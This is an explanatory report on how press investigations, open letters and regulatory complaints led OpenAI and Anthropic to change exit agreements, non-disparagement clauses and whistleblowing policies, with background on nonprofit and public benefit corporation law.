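# Public reporting and open letters that changed AI companies' governing documents

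## The documents that govern an AI company and who can enforce them

An AI company's governing documents set its structure, powers and rules of conduct. They range from a certificate of incorporation, which is filed with a state, to internal rules that management can rewrite quickly. Since 2024, journalists, former employees, campaigners and outside experts have tried to change these documents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly by publishing investigations, open letters and comparisons of old and new versions. Some of the documents later changed. It is unclear how far the publications caused those changes, or by what route, and much of the answer depends on who had the legal power to enforce each document.

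Five kinds of document can govern an AI company. One belongs to the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate (or articles) of incorporation, including its charitable purpose | The board, usually with notice to charity regulators | The state attorney general; sometimes a director or a person with a special interest | Yes, in state filings |
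| PBC's certificate of incorporation | The board together with a majority of the voting stock | Stockholders above a minimum holding | Yes, in state filings |
| Employment or exit contract | Company and employee together | Either of them, in court | Usually not |
| Voluntary safety framework | The company alone | At first nobody; since 2026 California's attorney general, for large developers | Yes, once the company publishes it |
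| Internal conduct policy | The company alone | Management | Only if the company publishes it or someone leaks it |

### A charity's purpose

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its original certificate of incorporation is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry. In the certificate, the founders stated that the corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. They also ruled out private gain and irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to that purpose. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial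 general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A board can make such an amendment without anyone else's vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, a majority of the governing body can amend the certificate of a corporation without stock, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold, and OpenAI's 2015 bylaws made the directors its only members. Redirecting a charity's assets to a new purpose is harder. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, point to Delaware case law that treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. They add that a change of purpose typically requires notice to regulators. Outsiders can follow these changes in the public file that the California Attorney General keeps on each charity, but they need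 to check carefully. In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues still gave the 2015 purpose as the current one.

An attorney general is a US state's chief law officer, who supervises charities and enforces consumer protection law. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives that office the "primary responsibility" for making charities comply with their articles. A member of the public usually has no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because a charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite class, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. If every one of them could sue, the charity would spend its funds on lawyers. A private trust, by contrast, names its beneficiaries, and each of them can sue if the trustee misuses the money. In *Kania v. Chatham* (1979), the North Carolina Supreme Court stated the general rule that people do not have standing just because they believe a charitable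 trust should benefit them.

In the leading California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), three trustees of a medical college sued the other twenty-three for diverting its assets, worth more than $1.5 million, from their charitable purpose. The attorney general had declined to act, reasoning that the changes would not harm the public interest. The California Supreme Court called that test "clearly incorrect" because a charity must spend its assets on the purposes for which it received them, however worthy another use might be. It let the three trustees sue, partly because an attorney general may never learn of the wrongdoing or may not know the charity well enough to understand its significance.

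Other exceptions are narrow. A state may grant a private person "relator" status, permission to sue in the attorney general's place. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, asked California for this status, and the attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit also dismissed, for lack of standing, the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, according to a later brief by OpenAI (2026). A donor can still sue over his own gift. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge let Musk pursue the claim that he had attached conditions to his contributions, even though $38 million had reached OpenAI through an intermediary.

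Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business. Brody observed in the *Indiana Law Journal* that few attorneys general have the funding or inclination to enforce charity law aggressively. The law professor Michael Dorff makes a similar point in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, noting that attorneys general have standing by statute but rarely use it. Federal tax authorities are little help because they focus on whether a charity pursues some valid exempt purpose, and much less on whether that purpose is the one in its certificate. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) considers the whole arrangement antiquated and would replace it with a federal charter for leading AI developers.

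### A public benefit corporation's certificate

A PBC's certificate must name at least one public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $300 billion valuation that *Not for Private Gain* cited for OpenAI in April 2025, 2% came to $6 billion. A stock market listing therefore allows many more investors to sue.

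Stockholders who qualify to sue face a standard that favors directors. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 decision about MPower Financing, a PBC that was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The deal let the lenders raise their stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have pursued the best price. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that PBC directors have no duty to put price above everything else. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The same protection would apply if a stockholder sued for more public benefit.

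Amending the certificate takes a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Outsiders can read the certificate. A PBC must also give its stockholders a progress report at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it to. A certificate can be stricter than the statute. For example, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements that set the conditions for OpenAI's conversion, provides for a clause requiring the new PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

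### Contracts, safety frameworks and internal policies

An exit agreement is a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign. The employee usually gives up legal claims and accepts continuing duties. Like an employment contract, it binds the people who signed it. Either side can sue to enforce it, and both must agree to change it, though the company can always release the employee from a promise. Outsiders rarely see the text. Employees who signed the agreement are best placed to object to it, but if it includes a non-disparagement clause, they have promised not to criticise the company, including over the agreement itself.

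A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on the safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. At first, nobody outside the company could sue a developer just for ignoring its framework, because the public had no contract with the developer and no statute required a framework, so regulators had nothing specific to enforce. Laws against deceptive business practices offered an indirect route to enforcement, since a company that advertises safeguards it does not apply may be misleading its customers, but the company could fix the problem by changing its advertising.

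The remaining pressure was reputational, through bad press, resignations, wary customers and attention from legislators. Some executives had said this was why they published their commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2018 of the company's Charter, its public statement of principles, that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable". *Not for Private Gain* quotes the remark but questions whether such accountability is enough, arguing that a restructured OpenAI could promise to honour the Charter and easily abandon the promise later. The position changed for large developers in 2026, when SB 53, a California law passed the year before, began to require them to publish a framework and follow it.

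Internal conduct policies are rules a company sets for its own staff and products and might not publish. They cover topics ranging from conflicts of interest to what a chatbot may discuss with a child. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) mentions several, including new corporate governance guidelines and a strengthened conflict-of-interest policy. Management decides whether to enforce these rules. The public can't criticize an unpublished policy until someone discloses it.

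### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2024

OpenAI was governed by several of these documents at once. By 2019 its board had concluded that donations, which came to $130.5 million, would never pay for the computing power it needed, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary through a company that served as its general partner. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and the nonprofit got the rest. Microsoft held its stake one level down, in a further subsidiary whose operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Directors with a financial stake had to be a minority of the nonprofit's board, and they could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious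 project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter was voluntary on its own, but investors and employees signed agreements that put it ahead of profit, which gave it some contractual weight. The nonprofit's certificate also allowed two attorneys general to enforce the underlying mission.

### The enforcement claim and its rivals

The enforcement claim is that public writing affects AI companies mainly by holding them to text they have already adopted. A critic finds a promise in a certificate, charter or framework and shows that the company has broken it or is about to. The company then keeps or restores the promise, either out of embarrassment or because someone with legal power insists. *Not for Private Gain* argues that if OpenAI oversteps its charitable commitment, the remedy is to enforce that commitment. If the claim is right, critics should succeed mainly where an earlier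 text exists, and the revised document should resemble the old promise more than the critics' demands. Cases where companies dropped written commitments despite heavy criticism, with no visible consequences, would be evidence against the claim.

A rival account, the new-text view, is that public reporting and open letters cause companies to adopt rules they never had. The best evidence for it would be a clause with no precedent in any earlier document, adopted by a company that had made no relevant promise, especially if the clause follows wording a critic proposed. A company restoring an earlier promise would be only weak evidence for this view.

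On the alerting view, writing works only by alerting someone with the power to compel a change, typically a public official. This fits the worry in *Holt* that attorneys general may not hear of wrongdoing, and California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* lists media reports among the sources of leads for the office's investigations. If this view is right, companies will make changes after an official contacts them and will not where no official has jurisdiction. This is hard to test because, according to the same guide, the office does not confirm or deny complaints or discuss pending investigations, and it settles many problems informally. A change that looks voluntary may therefore have had an official behind it.

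On the coincidence view, reporting and open letters merely accompany changes that have other causes, such as investors' demands, competition, lawsuits or new legislation. OpenAI, for example, told California's attorney general in 2025 that its recent investments were conditional on near-term changes to its structure. Evidence that a company planned a change before it was criticised would support this view, as would the same change at a rival that nobody had criticised. A reversal within days of an article, in a text that had stood for years, would be hard to explain as coincidence.

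These accounts can overlap. The enforcement claim is about which text the pressure rests on and the alerting view is about who applies it, so a letter that quotes a charity's certificate to an attorney general fits both. Cases where the accounts conflict are better tests. If a company returns to its own unenforceable framework after criticism, with no official in a position to act, that is evidence against the alerting view. If an official extracts a term that no earlier document contained, that is an exception to the enforcement claim. Some exceptions are compatible with the enforcement claim because it is qualified by "mainly", but a single clear counterexample would defeat the alerting view because it is stated with "only".

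## May 2024: press reports on OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI stopped threatening to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement, which included a promise never to criticise the company. It had made this threat for years, and dropped it six days after a journalist reported it. There is no public sign that an official ordered the change, and neither OpenAI's Charter nor its certificate of incorporation dealt with what former staff could say. This makes the case awkward for the enforcement claim.

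### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which its contracts called units. The units vested, or became the employee's own, over a period of service. Because OpenAI was private, employees couldn't sell vested units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company arranges for holders to sell to buyers it has approved. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI had held only three tender offers by June 2024, the first in mid-2021. An employee excluded from them had almost no way to turn units into cash.

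Most of what outsiders know about the exit papers comes from two reports by Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement, and five days later Vox published her second report with many of the documents. When employees joined, their equity paperwork said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or forfeit their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so a new employee who noticed the requirement had little reason to worry about it. Departing employees received a letter repeating the 60-day rule, signed by Jason Kwon, later the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people.

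Besides the waiver, the release barred the former employee from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post about which former employees were still bound, quotes the secrecy clause, under which the employee must "now and forever keep the terms" confidential. The post also interprets a "non-interference" clause as forbidding anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the clause covered only the poaching of business relationships, and the post concedes that he might be right. The penalty for breaking the agreement, or for refusing to sign it, was the loss of all vested units. OpenAI's "consideration", the legal term for what a party gives in an exchange, was only equity the employee had already earned.

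In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days instead of 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

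One former employee turned down the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat, to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would keep his units but be unable to sell them. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could do this to everyone who refused and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

OpenAI drew these powers from the incorporation documents of Aestas, a holding company it had set up to handle employees' equity. The documents allowed OpenAI to decide who could sell in a tender offer and to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed. CNBC later reported on another clause, under which OpenAI could buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". Former employees said they had reported each grant to the tax authorities as having a fair market value of $0, and some asked OpenAI whether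 it could now take their units for nothing. The company answered that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0, but it did not say that the clause forbade such a repurchase.

### One employee's choice

Suppose an engineer resigns with $500,000 in savings and vested units worth $3 million at the last sale price. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative, and the example ignores tax.

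A departing employee who signs the agreement keeps her units and can offer them for sale at the next tender, but she can never criticise OpenAI in public or explain why she is silent. In at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each. Anyone holding more than that would need at least one more round to sell everything, and would depend on the company's goodwill until then.

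If she refuses, OpenAI can cancel the units or keep her out of the tender. If she puts the chance of that at one in five, her expected loss is a fifth of $3 million, or $600,000, which is more than all her savings. Even if she puts the chance at 2%, her expected loss is $60,000. Someone with a specific thing to disclose may accept that loss, but it is a lot to give up for the freedom to make some criticism she hasn't thought of yet. OpenAI could therefore get nearly everyone to sign without ever carrying out the threat.

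She could also sign and speak anyway, betting that OpenAI would not risk acting against her. This would avoid a dispute now, but it would put the same $3 million at risk later and expose her to a lawsuit for breach of contract. The secrecy clause made each of these judgements harder because she could not learn from former employees whether anyone had refused to sign or what had happened to them.

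### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and declined to sign the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". TIME valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He explained the decision a year later on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He and his wife talked it over, consulted friends and took legal advice. A very powerful argument for signing, in their view, was that OpenAI would never really sue, so he could sign, keep the money and criticise the company anyway. He suspected that many colleagues had accepted that argument. Others had not noticed there was anything to decide. He knew of friends who signed on their last day without reading all the pages, and the condition about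 equity came well before the promise not to criticise in the document. He was also unsure whether such terms were standard. Many technology companies do use non-disparagement clauses, but they usually pay departing employees extra for agreeing.

Refusing was easier for him than for most people because he already had enough money to live on and expected superintelligent AI to transform the world by about 2030, which made him care less about being rich afterwards. He was still frightened, mostly of breaking the law by accident. He expected "a little news story" and some sympathy from people who worry about AI safety.

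Kokotajlo thought that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, had made a similar choice a little earlier. Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year and had no vested units, so OpenAI was offering him something he did not yet own. That is an ordinary severance bargain, and Kokotajlo assumed the company saw no need to reverse it.

His refusal mattered to the reporting because the secrecy clause did not apply to him. He was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality terms he had agreed to when he joined OpenAI, but he could confirm publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing, and Piper cited him by name. People who had signed would have broken the agreement just by admitting that it existed.

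### From the first report to the release

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led its team working on the control of future superhuman AI, had resigned that week. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why so few former employees said more. Piper attributed this to the exit agreement. After publication, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company took this as a change of policy, but when Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

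On Saturday 18 May, Sam Altman apologised in a post on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and promised that OpenAI would not use it: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Staff, he said, had been rewriting the standard papers for about a month. He invited any worried former employee to contact him, but did not release anyone from the promise not to criticise the company.

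Piper's second report, on Wednesday 22 May, compared Altman's apology with company documents. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon dated the provision to 2019 and wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago". Vox asked how the clauses had got into documents that Altman signed if he did not know about them. Kwon did not answer directly but apologised for the distress to former staff.

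Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They prove only that he adopted the terms, since chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But it is harder to believe that nobody explained to him how the company would treat equity that made up much of his employees' pay. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attended a staff meeting shortly before Vox published the papers, at which Altman denied knowing of the clause. As Futurism recounts, Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees". The declaration accompanied a brief that, according to Fortune (2025), twelve former employees asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov's account is good evidence of what Altman told staff, but he was inferring what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else.

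OpenAI went much further on the day of the second report, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On Thursday 23 May it told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement (CNBC, 2024). On that wording, Kokotajlo kept his equity too. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the terms that barred former employees from soliciting its staff or clients.

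### What changed and what OpenAI only promised

The May memo left OpenAI in control of share sales. Piper had called on the company to commit to not barring anyone from selling because they had refused to sign or had criticised it. OpenAI replied only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". In late May one former employee asked in writing whether the company would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report on 11 June. About a week later, OpenAI circulated new rules, which CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes.

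| Term | Before 17 May 2024 | OpenAI's position by the end of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units of people who do not sign | OpenAI could cancel them after 60 days | It told former employees in writing that it would not |
| Non-disparagement clause for future leavers | Part of the standard exit papers | It announced the clause's removal |
| Non-disparagement promises already made | Binding for life | It released people, unless the promise was mutual |
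| Forced buyout at "fair market value" | Allowed at OpenAI's sole discretion | It promised not to enforce the clause and to revise the documents |
| Limits on share sales | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two tender offers | It set the same limit for both |
| Former staff working for competitors | Sold separately, outside the official tender | It admitted them on the same terms as other former staff |
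| Tenders with more sellers than buyers | No published rule | It gave current staff priority |

Several of these were promises about how OpenAI would use its powers. In June the company promised not to use the buyout clause but left it in the documents pending a later revision, and it is not public whether or when that revision happened. The May memo was also a unilateral statement, and nobody signed an amended contract. A court would probably not let OpenAI sue a person who had relied on the memo, but an amended contract would have been safer.

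The exception for mutual agreements covered few people but may have mattered a good deal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees. A clause is mutual when the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. Employees usually get such terms by negotiating individually, which senior people are best placed to do, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most. OpenAI also had a reason to keep these agreements, since waiving only the employee's half would have let former employees criticise the company while it was still bound not to criticise them.

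The reported terms of the memo also did not lift the duty to keep the agreement secret. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee said they had received the release and wanted to acknowledge it publicly, and suggested that others who stayed quiet might have the same difficulty. The secrecy clause is one plausible cause, because people cannot announce their release from an agreement without admitting that they signed it. Their silence made it hard for outsiders to count how many people OpenAI had released.

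The new rules on share sales have held up well. In a December report on a large tender offer, Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had loosened its rules after criticism. Even the founders of its competitor Anthropic could potentially sell any OpenAI shares they still held. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares to OpenAI in August 2026. The June rules did not cover the rounds in which OpenAI had let current staff donate equity units to charity, with tax advantages. According to HR Grapevine (2025), OpenAI reopened donations to current and former staff only in November 2025, after a pause for its restructuring.

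Former OpenAI employees still cannot sell their equity whenever they like. A researcher named Ho, who had recently left OpenAI to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his vested equity, a large share of his net worth. He did not accuse OpenAI of threatening his equity, but people in his position have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever the terms of their exit agreements.

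### Why OpenAI moved within days

OpenAI gave its assurance about equity within about a day of the first report, before Vox had published any of the leaked documents. The documents alone therefore can't explain that step, although Piper had written that she had seen the agreement, which made a flat denial risky. Their publication did coincide with the second, larger step. On 18 May, Altman was offering to sort things out with individuals who contacted him. The published documents bore his signature and put his own account in doubt, so a private appeal to him was no longer much of a remedy. By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI was promising to contact former employees itself and release them.

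The agreement's legal weakness probably mattered as well, because a term that might fail in court is useful mainly while nobody tests it, and the publicity made a test much more likely. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer called the agreement "completely unenforceable", with caveats. The lawyer argued that an employee who agrees to sign a general release has not agreed to lifelong silence, so there was no meeting of minds on that term, and OpenAI could not add it later without giving something in return. The lawyer had not seen the contracts or researched California law, and was relying on general principles. California law offers some further support, since employers there cannot use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees from speaking about harassment, retaliation and other unlawful acts at work. Fortune (2024) explained this in a March report on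 a former TikTok employee who was fighting a similar clause tied to his shares. OpenAI's own conduct also suggests the term was weak, since the company dropped the threat of cancellation and turned to tender offers when a former employee brought in a lawyer.

Dropping the threat to cancel vested units also cost OpenAI no money, since by its own account it had never cancelled anyone's. Share sales were different because buyers would take only a limited amount of stock, so each dollar sold by a former employee might displace a dollar sold by a current one. OpenAI had also argued that it could not lawfully include competitors' staff in the official tender without showing them confidential financial information. It took a month and a further round of press reports for OpenAI to change its rules on share sales, and it still gave current staff priority.

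Angering employees was riskier for OpenAI than angering anyone else. The clause threatened current staff as well, since they could all expect to leave one day. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Someone who resigned in early June wrote in a staff channel that "my trust in them has been completely broken", and asked Altman how people could trust him with AGI if he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing employees. Altman had particular reason to care about losing the staff's trust. After the board dismissed him six months earlier, he had returned partly because most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Kokotajlo also gave much of the credit to his former colleagues, whom he had not expected "to really come out and support" him and make OpenAI change its policies.

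Other controversies may have led OpenAI to act faster. Fortune (2024) listed several from the same two weeks, including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. These could have given OpenAI a reason to settle the dispute it was most clearly losing, but they do not explain why it released people who had already signed the agreements.

The only real evidence that the timing was a coincidence is OpenAI's statement that it had begun to correct the papers about a month before the first report. Some correction may well have been coming. But representatives were still pressing people to sign within seven days that spring, and OpenAI did not mention a rewrite in its first reply to Piper. Kokotajlo also resigned and refused to sign roughly a month before the report, so his objection may have drawn the team's attention to the clause. Even by OpenAI's account,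 the planned correction concerned the papers for future leavers. The release of past employees came after the press reports.

No official is known to have intervened in those six days, and a complaint by whistleblowers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission became public only in July. An official could have inquired privately, and fear of a lawsuit is a kind of legal pressure. However, the reports mainly alerted OpenAI's own staff and the former employees who had signed. Those former employees could have challenged the contracts in court, but the visible pressure came from employees who could complain or resign and had no power to compel the company. This counts against the "only" in the alerting view.

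### Undoing a document

The enforcement claim fits this episode poorly. OpenAI had already adopted the exit agreement, and enforcing it would have required former employees to stay silent or forfeit their vested equity. Piper's reporting helped undo that agreement. The new terms resembled what the critics wanted, and no earlier OpenAI document is known to have contained them.

The reporting arguably held OpenAI to its stated values. A company spokesperson apologised that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be". Piper contrasted the secrecy of the agreement with OpenAI's professed commitment to transparency. A source close to the company complained to her that documents meant to put the mission first had become a means of retaliation.

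This argument has some merit, because a company with no public ideals would have been less embarrassed. But a mission to benefit all of humanity does not determine whether an exit contract may contain a non-disparagement clause, or whether mutual clauses should survive. OpenAI already had that mission when it introduced the provision in 2019. If values this general count as an adopted text, critics can cite one in support of almost any demand, and the enforcement claim becomes impossible to disprove. People instead invoked a Silicon Valley custom, unrelated to OpenAI's mission, that companies do not take back vested equity.

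OpenAI had also made a more specific promise in 2023, when it publicly pledged 20% of its computing power over four years to the team that Sutskever and Leike led. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never supplied the promised computing power. OpenAI is not known to have restored the pledge. Critics got nothing even though they could cite an explicit commitment, while former employees, who had no such commitment to cite, got most of what they wanted on the exit agreements within a week. The most likely reason for the difference is cost, since computing power was scarce and expensive, while dropping the exit clause was inexpensive.

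Enforcement came later in the episode, after OpenAI had made a new promise. On 18 May, Altman wrote that vested equity was vested equity. Piper could then compare that statement with the company's power to block sales, and in June CNBC could compare it with the buyout clause. OpenAI then gave up the forced buyouts and put former staff under the same sales limit as current staff.

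## June 2024 onwards: new rules on employees' freedom to speak

OpenAI's concessions in May and June 2024 covered the contracts of its former staff. They left open what employees of other AI companies could say, and where anyone could report a safety concern that didn't involve a crime. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted written rules on these points. Anthropic's rules are the better test of the rival accounts, because Anthropic added to its safety framework a promise that critics had asked for and that it had apparently never made before.

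### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. Six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

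The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, except that confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

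- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through vested pay
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

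Protecting employees who published confidential information was the hardest of these requests for a company to accept. The signatories said employees should remain free to go public until an adequate anonymous channel existed, and should try that channel first once it did. This condition would have given a company that disliked leaks a reason to build the channel.

OpenAI had already conceded much of what the signatories wanted on contracts. Its spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the board's new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had opened the hotline in April, so the letter can't have led to it. The hotline took concerns to the company, whereas the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and outside experts. No company is known to have adopted all four principles.

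### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, and followed up with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. HRKatha (2024) dates the letter to 1 July and reports that it called for swift and aggressive enforcement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises the *Washington Post*, the main allegations were that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, and made them waive their right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC pays a share of large penalties to people whose information leads to them, so a waiver removes much of the financial reason to come forward.

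SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Contract wording alone can break the rule, so OpenAI's usual defence, that it had never taken anyone's equity, would have been weak. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not protect an engineer who wanted to tell the public about a dangerous model.

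The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint. It normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have investigated and closed the matter without saying so publicly. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements "may be stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators. In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to say how much of the 20% of computing power pledged to safety research it was supplying. These questions fit the enforcement claim well, since the senators were checking promises OpenAI had already made. The senators also went beyond OpenAI's written commitments by asking it to drop any other term it could use against critics, such as its power to block equity sales.

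### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI (2024) told staff in the three-page document that they had a responsibility to report suspected misconduct and should be able to do so without fear of reprisal. On its page about the policy, OpenAI also states that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office, which almost directly addresses the whistleblowers' complaint. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for other developers to publish their policies, attributes OpenAI's decision to public pressure over its non-disparagement agreements. This is plausible, but by October OpenAI had faced press reports, an open letter, a regulatory complaint and questions from senators, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

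The appeal was part of a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns. AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and complained to the company that its legal team, whose job is to protect OpenAI, had too much control over reports. It also objected that the policy set no deadline for telling an employee what had happened to a report.

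In January 2026, OpenAI issued a 13-page revision of its Raising Concerns Policy that makes AI safety concerns a separate category from misconduct. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), examples of these concerns include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and the compliance team now has the central role in handling reports. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. AIWI counted eight of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met.

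OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. SB 53, which took effect that month with its own whistleblowing rules, was another obvious reason for the rewrite, and the new policy links to the attorney general's page on whistleblowing. But AIWI found no commitment in the policy to several things the law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report, so legal compliance probably explains the timing better than it explains all of the contents.

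### Anthropic's secret agreements

At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered for the company on the forum within days (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). His forum account was new and unverified, so another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that McCandlish's reply was the company's position.

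McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

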